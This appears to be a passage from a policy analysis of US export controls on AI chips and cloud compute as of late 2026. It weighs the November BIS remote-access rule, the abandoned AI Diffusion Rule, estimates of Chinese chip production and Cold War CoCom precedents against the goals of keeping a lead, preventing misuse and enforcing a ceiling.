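This is a small installation. It draws about one megawatt before cooling, while BIS advised exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The new limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy in a year without a licence.

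A developer that trains a model at the limit for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and gets 35% of the chips' peak speed (slightly more than the 30% assumed so far) can perform

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 250 times as much. Dividing another model's training compute by the same speed gives the time needed to train it at the limit.

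| Training run | FLOP | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 60 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 8 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| ESM3, a protein model | 10^24 | 6 weeks |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, at 1% of its training compute | 5.8 × 10^22 | under 3 days |

Nobody can train a frontier model in a useful amount of time without exceeding the limit. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 within the limit would be slow but possible, and anyone can adapt an open-weight model over a weekend.

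Running a model is easier still. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the limit allows 94 eight-chip H200 servers, each of which can hold a trillion-weight model. At 1,000 tokens a second per server, they could serve about 177,000 people who each ask 23 questions a day, or run nearly 1,900 AI agents continuously.

BIS writes that the rule keeps chips from reaching a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". (The Trump administration now calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) The arithmetic supports this claim for training but not for running. BIS also lists uses it fears, including more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A large state programme might well need more than 94 servers for these uses, but a small group wouldn't.

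A Chinese company can probably rent more chips by using several operators. BIS counts the compute that a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides to restricted companies, not the total that one company rents around the world. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and run a chatbot on all of them, because the copies of a model don't need to communicate. This wouldn't work well for training, which needs very fast connections between chips. It also wouldn't replace China's present rentals, since providing a million H100s this way would take more than 1,300 separate data centres.

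The limit therefore fits the aim of keeping a lead. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Because the number is fixed, the lead it protects should grow. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a 90-day run at the limit could match GPT-5 in a little over three years. That would defeat a government's attempt to deny everyone GPT-5's abilities, but the leading developers would be much further ahead by then.

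### Large customers and small ones

To keep a lead, a government needs cloud companies to identify a few large customers. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, somebody who rents 758 H100s pays about $1.1 million a month. A data centre's operator already knows a good deal about a customer of that size, and tracing the customer's owners costs little compared with the rent.

Preventing misuse would be much more intrusive, because cloud companies would have to check every customer, regardless of size or nationality. At the same price per chip, a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour, so a group can get a day of advice from an open-weight model for under $400. The November rule covers only companies from the restricted countries, so it doesn't apply to an American extremist or a German ransomware gang.

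Knowing a customer's name wouldn't help much either. Most people who plan an attack aren't on any list, and the operator would have to look at what customers run to tell whether they are designing a drug or a toxin. Even then, the group could run a smaller model on a gaming computer at home. Checks on every small rental would therefore cost a lot and stop few attackers, at least where an open-weight model is good enough for them.

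Checks on users do more good at companies that host closed models, since those companies can also refuse requests. Chatham House's proposal to check who uses frontier systems through the cloud is most convincing for these services.

One compromise might be to identify anyone who rents more than, say, a hundred chips, whatever their nationality. That would miss the person who asks 23 questions a day, but it could catch a gang that wants to run a thousand copies of a hacking agent, or a small hostile state training its own model through a front company. Officials could use the same records both to keep a lead and to limit large-scale misuse. The November rule creates much of the necessary paperwork but covers only restricted countries.

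### Renting instead of selling

If a government has decided to let China have some American computing power, renting has advantages over selling. Once a million H200s are in China, the Chinese government can use them for as long as they last. If Chinese companies instead rent the same number in Malaysia, the operators can end their access within hours, for example if a war over Taiwan begins.

An operator can also monitor rented chips in ways that a seller can't monitor chips it has sold. Its billing records show how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which could help identify a large training run, which keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks. Under case-by-case review, unlike a flat ban, BIS could require regular usage reports as a condition of a licence, without anyone reading the customer's data.

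However, cutting off access doesn't take back what the customer has already made. A developer that has trained a model on rented chips can copy the weights home and run the model on Huawei's chips. Cutting off access therefore works well against companies that rent chips to run models, but much less well against those that train models and leave. A government worried about China's best models would want to limit renting chips for training and could be more relaxed about renting them to run chatbots. The November rule applies the same threshold to both uses.

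Oversight also depends on the operator being trustworthy. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, runs data centres in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. If the allegations are true, its customer records would have been of little use.

American data centres look like the best place to rent chips to Chinese companies, because American investigators and courts can easily reach their operators. If the new rule pushes Chinese customers from Malaysia to Texas, it will improve oversight but do little to lengthen the American lead.

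The threat of withdrawal also gives Chinese companies a reason to stop relying on American chips. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Singh. But other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for most of their training, and the Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure computing capacity abroad just before the rule arrived. For now, they seem to want to rent American chips even though they know Washington may cut off their access.

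### Does BIS have the authority?

Critics of the rule have a good legal argument. If BIS already had the power to control remote access, it is hard to see why it asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law allows everything in the rule. BIS can reply that it is regulating chips, which the law plainly covers, and that a chip's use has always mattered. That reply is fairly strong for a data centre that is about to buy chips, but weaker for one that has owned them for years and has only changed customers.

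BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 controls, and now maintains that "for an entity" always covered a data centre where a Chinese company took more than 50% of the compute. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past rentals "contestable", and many operators will be surprised, given the old advice that computing was a service. In May 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS was still telling data centres that might have received chips without a valid licence that they could keep using them until further notice.

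The 50% test also matters for small data centres. One with 400 H100s, all rented to a Chinese company, is well below the 12 million limit but would need a licence under this reading. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 400 of them to the same company without one. That difference is difficult to justify by any danger the Chinese company poses, since it has the same 400 chips in both cases.

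The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS has to defend it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the rule's wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

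Passing the Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the legal doubt. It might also let BIS close the Texas gap, because American export rules also cover goods inside the United States, and the bill concerns foreigners' access to anything those rules cover.

### Middlemen, cost and confidentiality

A Chinese developer that can't rent chips could pay somebody else to rent them and train its model, but the rule covers this. If a start-up in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and trains a model for a company in Shenzhen, BIS counts those chips as serving the Shenzhen company. Holland & Knight quotes wording that would also cover a customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (D:5 is the official name for the group of embargoed countries). Read literally, that wording might cover a French developer that rents chips abroad and sells a Chinese importer access to its chatbot.

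A chip seller that supplies a data centre is thus responsible for finding out about the clients of developers who rent the chips. It can rely on what the data centre tells it unless there are warning signs, which a clever middleman will avoid giving. Large schemes are harder to hide than small ones because they involve more money. A front company that rents 10,000 H100s pays about $14 million a month, and an investigator can ask where the money comes from.

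The paperwork falls on many companies that have nothing to do with China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns the owners, operators and lenders of data centres in allied countries that the rule may affect their customer relationships. A big cloud company can spread the cost of lawyers over thousands of customers. A small operator may find it simpler to turn away everyone with a Chinese connection, including companies that BIS would have approved. That would lengthen the American lead slightly but reduce ordinary trade. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States. Nvidia has a financial interest, since it loses sales if data centres lose Chinese customers, but some of the lost business probably will go to Huawei.

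Data centres also have to disclose information they would normally keep secret. A chip supplier needs the results of a data centre's customer checks and must be able to give them to BIS, but the supplier also sells to that data centre's competitors. Operators could solve this by reporting directly to BIS, or to an independent auditor who tells the supplier only whether the data centre has passed.

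Checking renters is mostly a commercial problem when they are large corporate customers, but it would become a privacy problem if governments extended the checks to every small renter to prevent misuse. People rent servers partly to keep their work private. A hospital, for example, might rent one to adapt a model to its patients' records. An operator that had to look for dangerous uses would have to inspect the hospital's work too, while a group planning such a use could avoid inspection by buying its own server.

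## Can one chip regime serve all these goals?

One chip regime could probably collect the information needed for all three goals, but no single limit on chips would suit them all. The Biden administration came closest to trying a single regime with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do

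BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives two different reasons for the rule. It warns that a model trained on chemical or biological data could let non-experts make weapons cheaply, and it cites the need, under export control law, to maintain American technological leadership. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a commercial aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

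The AI Diffusion Framework required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but exempted most buyers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close allies, including Japan and Germany, could buy unlimited chips if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. China, Russia and the other embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India and Poland, got limited access.

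| Route for buyers in the middle tier | Limit, in high-end chips of the time |
|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year for each buyer, without a licence |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the whole country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| Trusted local company | Up to 320,000 over two years, in return for strict security |
| Trusted company from the United States or an ally | No fixed number, but at most 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one of these countries |

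American companies with trusted status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home.

The rule controlled models as well as chips. Exporting the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about double what the most advanced models at the time had used, required a licence. Data centres abroad that stored such weights had to meet security standards.

### A limit that stays put or one that moves

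The threshold for weights could rise. If matching the best open-weight model took more than 10^26 operations, BIS would control only closed models trained with more compute than the amount needed to match it. This makes sense for keeping a lead, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equally good one. But the control would also lapse once a dangerous capability had spread through open models. To deny the capability, officials would have had to limit the release of open weights, and the White House stressed that the rule didn't do this.

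The small-order allowance did not change. A buyer who ran 1,700 H100s for three months could perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly two-thirds of the number used to train Kimi K2.5. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after three years the same chips could train a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in January 2025, the level at which BIS thought a model's weights needed protection. The allowance also renewed every year, so by then the buyer could have three times as many chips.

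A fixed limit is practical because chipmakers plan products years ahead, officials can look the number up, and lobbyists get fewer chances to change it. But a fixed limit on total chips soon becomes small relative to new supply, because new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. After two years, a country cap of 50,000 chips would be about a sixth as large compared with the capacity the world was adding.

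A formula could adjust the limit without a political fight each time. But the goals require formulas that move it in opposite directions, because a limit meant to keep a fixed lead has to rise with the frontier, while one meant to deny a capability has to fall.

### Binding everyone or only the rival

The rule restricted more than a hundred countries that weren't its target, because a chip sold to a neutral country can end up in China. In late 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the argument over such countries as one between strategies of control and diffusion.

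Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips and models within a small group of allies. A host government can steal model weights from a data centre on its own soil, or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and would have found this easier if the company had been in Saudi Arabia. Supporters also fear that more countries will join the race to advanced AI, which would leave every developer less time for safety testing.

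Supporters of diffusion expect neutral countries to buy from China if they can't buy from the United States. Similarly, American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow. After Washington restricted chip sales to Saudi Arabia, the kingdom invested $400 million in the Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu.

The Carnegie Endowment thinks the two sides often disagree about timing. People who expect an abrupt AI breakthrough within a few years will accept large commercial losses to avoid exporting the chips, while those who expect AI to spread over decades, like electricity, will care more about who has the customers.

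To enforce a ceiling, governments need to know where the chips are and be able to inspect them, so chips can be in many countries as long as those countries have joined the agreement. For denying a capability to small groups, it hardly matters which country has the large clusters, but each additional data centre that stores a closed model's weights is another place where thieves could try to steal them.

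The Diffusion Rule was a compromise that the Carnegie Endowment would call a strategy of leverage, using access to American technology to win concessions. Companies could get far more chips by accepting security standards. The rule was politically awkward because it restricted most of the world but set no limit on what American laboratories could build. It therefore caused much of the diplomatic friction of a worldwide regime without the protection against loss of control that a ceiling might bring.

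### Why Washington dropped the rule

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD had argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI.

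The European Commission objected because the rule put only 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says this division fractured the EU's internal market, and that some of the rule's caps defied market logic and risked becoming obsolete.

SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* made the opposite criticism, arguing that the rule's design gave Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign and smaller cloud companies. If so, Microsoft objected to a rule that would have hurt its competitors more. Perhaps it thought the harm from losing foreign governments' trust would outweigh that advantage.

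The rule's defenders had a reasonable reply to the complaint about burdens. The White House said the great majority of orders were small enough to need no licence, which would have made those orders easier. The caps would mainly have affected buyers who wanted tens of thousands of chips, and orders of that size are the ones that matter for keeping a lead.

The defenders' worry about third countries also looks better founded now than it did in May 2025. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This shows that restricting only China left a large loophole, but not that the rule would have closed it, since some of the trade predates the rule and smugglers might have evaded its caps.

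The Trump administration's November 2026 rule addresses the same gap. It rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which had never been enforced, but imposed licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) likens the new rule to the old one in its title, although Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* says the Commerce Department had rejected reports that it was reviving the old rule.

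The main difference is that the Biden rule counted the chips going to each country, whoever used them, while the Trump rule counts the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese and other restricted companies. The newer approach is much less insulting to Brazil or Singapore than a national quota, and it better fits the aim of keeping a lead over China. But the Trump administration also cancelled the security standards and the control on model weights, the parts of the old rule that helped most against theft.

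### Counting chips or judging their quality

Limits on chip quality are easier to enforce than limits on a country's total compute, but a country can make up for weaker chips with more of them.

The second Trump administration decides which chips companies can sell to China by comparing them with the best American chips. AI Frontiers proposes comparing them with the best chip that China can make in commercial quantities. The H200 would fail that test, because it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. Under this rule, American companies could compete for Chinese customers, but faster progress at Nvidia wouldn't automatically give China better chips.

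AI Frontiers also proposes a minimum American advantage in total compute, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. Representative Moolenaar wants to stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1 and allow them again when it rises.

Both versions depend on knowing the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Suppose the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents. If the present ratio is 10 to 1, the figure given in AI Frontiers, a floor of 9 to 1 would allow sales of about 155,000 H200s. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimated, the ratio is 5 to 1, and the floor would allow no sales until the United States had added another 11 million.

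AI Frontiers admits the difficulty and suggests that officials decide which mistake would be worse, and choose a strict ratio if they fear China's progress more than lost sales. It also warns against updating the estimate only once a year, because an error would then affect a whole year's sales of chips that stay in use for several years.

Limiting sales to older chips works fairly well for keeping a fixed lead, but it does nothing to prevent misuse. Even chips no better than China's own can add a lot to its computing power, because China knows how to make chips like Huawei's 910C but can't make enough of them.

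### China's own chips

Estimates of Chinese chip production can look contradictory because some count chips and others measure computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips. But Chinese chips are much weaker than American ones. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

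| Estimate of Huawei's output | Year | Share of American or Nvidia output |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | 2026 | 1% to 2% of American output |
| CFR, assuming 2 million Huawei chips | 2026 | 4% of Nvidia's output |
| CFR, assuming 4 million Huawei chips | 2027 | 2% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI, with Chinese-made memory only | 2028 | about 1% of Nvidia's output |

The share falls even though CFR chose assumptions very generous to Huawei. The Institute for Progress's range is equivalent to about 210,000 to 550,000 H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

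The main shortage is memory rather than processor dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. It forecast that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of processor dies.

Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, the 2028 figures would give Nvidia roughly 100 times Huawei's total computing power, so Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's even as Chinese memory production grows. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would still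 reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies are nevertheless becoming less dependent on foreign chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Bernstein Research projects that Chinese-made chips will grow from 17% of China's AI chip supply in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and that capacity will exceed total demand by 2028, according to Forkast.

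That forecast can be compatible with Epoch AI's. If Chinese companies can only buy Chinese chips, they will plan for what those chips can do, and a small industry can then meet most of a small demand. The forecast still looks optimistic, because Huawei says domestic demand exceeds what it can supply, which is why it has no plan to export AI chips on a large scale (Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips to run its models (The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*).

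### Does denial use up the lever?

American controls have probably sped up this change, since Huawei's new customers used to buy from Nvidia. It is hard to say by how much, because Beijing was funding its own chipmakers before 2022, and in 2026 it held back H200s that Washington had approved. Rhodium Group thinks American policymakers came to treat Chinese self-reliance as a drawback they had already accepted, and concentrated on denying China the foreign help it would need.

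That help remains a weak point. As of early 2025, according to Rhodium Group, Japan and the Netherlands still allowed their companies to service machines in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would quickly replace them, and foreign governments would lose useful information about the factories. Rhodium Group suspected that this servicing was helping SMIC improve, and cited a report that the share of usable Huawei AI chips from its production line had risen from 20% to 40% in a year.

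How much China's self-reliance in chips matters depends on the goal. A government that wants to keep a lead can tolerate a China that makes all its own chips, provided it makes few of them. But a threat to stop selling chips works only if the buyer needs them. A government that hopes to bargain for a ceiling in the 2030s therefore loses leverage each time a Chinese company switches to Huawei, even if the American lead stays the same.

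Self-reliance also makes China's chips harder for foreigners to track. Someone who mainly wants a verifiable ceiling might rather see China with a million American chips that report their location than with half a million Huawei chips, but anyone seeking the largest lead would prefer the half million. They would disagree even if they accepted the same numbers.

### What the Cold War controls achieved

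Chip controls have a precedent in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. For 45 years, officials met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, without a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* uses this history to argue that controls on China will leak and grow.

The evidence on CoCom's effect is mixed. The official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of 2–5 years. Later, the Defense Department used documents from a Soviet defector to estimate that Soviet acquisition of foreign technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within a decade. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also cites the economist Philip Hanson, who judged that the embargo was "probably" an important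 constraint on Soviet military power.

CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members agreed on a narrow list. In the 1970s they granted thousands of exceptions a year. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict personal computers, which almost anybody could buy in a shop. American officials also began tightening and loosening controls to punish or reward Soviet behaviour. Several allies refused to use CoCom as a political tool.

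The Japanese company Toshiba Machine turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were evading export controls to sell similar ones. It then evaded the controls too, and Soviet shipyards used its machines to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered this in 1987.

Controls on AI chips look more promising than the embargo on the Soviet Union in one respect, because very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, while many could make a milling machine. But the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it obtained, which probably preserved the Western lead as much as the embargo did. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that Chinese companies absorb and improve foreign technology much better.

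Each new purpose for a chip control regime adds goods, buyers and countries to its control list, and allies who accept one purpose may reject the next. American policy in 2025 showed signs of this. Washington restricted exports of the H20 chip in April and had allowed them again by August, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals. If a government trades a control away, other countries will reasonably doubt that it was ever vital to security.

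### Two licence requests

Two hypothetical applications show how far the goals diverge. In the first, a private laboratory in a friendly country wants 500 H100s, and US officials have never heard of it. In the second, a large Chinese cloud company wants 100,000 H200s.

An official trying to deny dangerous capabilities to small groups would worry more about the laboratory. Its 500 chips could train a protein model the size of ESM3 in about 11 weeks, or run 62 copies of a large open-weight model, one per server. The official would want to know who owns the laboratory, what it plans to train and who will have access. Refusing the laboratory might prevent the training of a specialised biology model, but it would not stop someone who only wants advice from a chatbot.

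An official trying to keep a lead over China would approve the same order quickly, with a ban on resale. If the laboratory secretly shipped every chip to China, the chips would add about 0.02% to China's compute.

The order for 100,000 H200s would add about 3.6% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, which shortens the American lead by about five days in the simple model used earlier. These national figures leave out much of what the customer would gain, so an official who relied on them could easily conclude that the sale is harmless. If the company connected all the chips into one cluster, it could do a training run of 2.3 × 10^26 operations in three months, about three and a half times as much compute as GPT-5 took. The sale would also equal between a fifth and a half of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

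The official worried about small groups has little reason to refuse the cloud company, except that its chips might bring the next open-weight model five days sooner. He would care more about whether the company screens its customers.

| Aim or rule | 500 H100s for the unknown laboratory | 100,000 H200s for the Chinese cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a capability to small groups | Check owners and purpose, then decide | Approve if the company screens its customers |
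| Keep a set gap | Approve, with a ban on resale | Depends on the estimated ratio |
| Get the largest possible lead | Approve, with a ban on resale | Refuse |
| Enforce a ceiling | Approve for an inspected site in a treaty country | Approve for an inspected site if China has joined |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No licence needed | Presumption of denial |
| Rules in December 2026 | Licence needed in about 45 countries | Case by case, and Beijing must also agree |

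Whether the sale preserves the set gap depends on which estimate is used. Under the 9 to 1 floor, the sale fits within the 155,000 chips that AI Frontiers' estimate allows, but it is far over the limit by ChinaTalk's estimate.

If regulators rank orders by size, they will review the Chinese company's first and may never review the laboratory's. That suits the goal of keeping a lead but not that of preventing misuse. The Diffusion Rule would have required the laboratory only to certify that it hadn't exceeded its yearly allowance, even though BIS had justified the rule partly by the danger of non-experts making weapons.

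### Layers, or a regime for each danger

Chatham House's proposal to combine three barriers is appealing because if each stopped half of all attempts, independently of the others, only one in eight would succeed. This model roughly fits a company trying to train a frontier model in secret, because the company needs chips, money and either a data centre or a cloud account.

Adding barriers doesn't help against a small group that has already downloaded a model, so barriers are most useful if each one addresses a different danger. Limits on chip sales can slow a rival state, checks on hosted models can stop some criminals, and protecting model weights can make theft harder for both.

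A further step would be to create a separate regime for each danger, with its own members as well as its own limits. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, shows why membership matters. Founded in 1996, it has 42 members, names no target, and leaves each government to decide what it exports. At first, most members cared mainly about disruptive states such as North Korea and Iran. The broad membership became a weakness when Russia, a member, obstructed updates to the control lists. CoCom could be much stricter because it excluded the country it was aimed at.

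A regime for keeping a lead over China can't include China, but a ceiling on AI development has to, because Chinese developers could otherwise exceed it. Rules on DNA orders also need Chinese suppliers to take part. Putting all these rules in one regime would force governments either to admit China to the body that restricts it or to leave it out of agreements that depend on its participation.

The main objection is that China may refuse to treat the subjects as separate. It could reasonably ask why it should open its laboratories to inspectors from a country that is trying to keep it behind. The demands on each side in the 2026 talks were too small to test this. Separate regimes would also strain BIS, a small agency that would probably have to work on several of them.

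### What one regime can share

Controls aimed at different dangers could share more of their record-keeping than their rules. A register of large chip clusters would help officials estimate China's access to compute abroad, look for suspicious customers, and prepare for inspections under a future treaty. Some parts of such a system are emerging. The Vanguard USA reported in November that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, and Rhodium Group expected American rules to move towards tracking individual exported chips. But a register that depends on exporters would not include Huawei's chips, so a ceiling would still need China's cooperation.

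Customer checks can also serve several purposes if cloud companies ask their larger customers who owns them and what they are doing. Regulators could then apply different rules to the answers.

Location checks are the easiest control to share across these goals because each goal requires checking whether chips are where they should be. The response to missing chips would depend on the goal. Five hundred missing H100s might justify an urgent search if officials suspected a weapons project, but would hardly affect the AI balance between the US and China.

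These goals can't share a single limit, because one needs a limit that rises and another needs one that falls. A single regime also can't both exempt American laboratories, as keeping a lead requires, and bind them, as a ceiling requires.

Even with a shared register, governments would have to decide who may read it. A ceiling works only if each side can check the other, so Chinese inspectors would need to see the American list. They could also use it to choose which buildings to sabotage if they feared that the United States was about to pull far ahead. An international agency could hold both lists and publish only the totals, but each government would have to trust it with the addresses.
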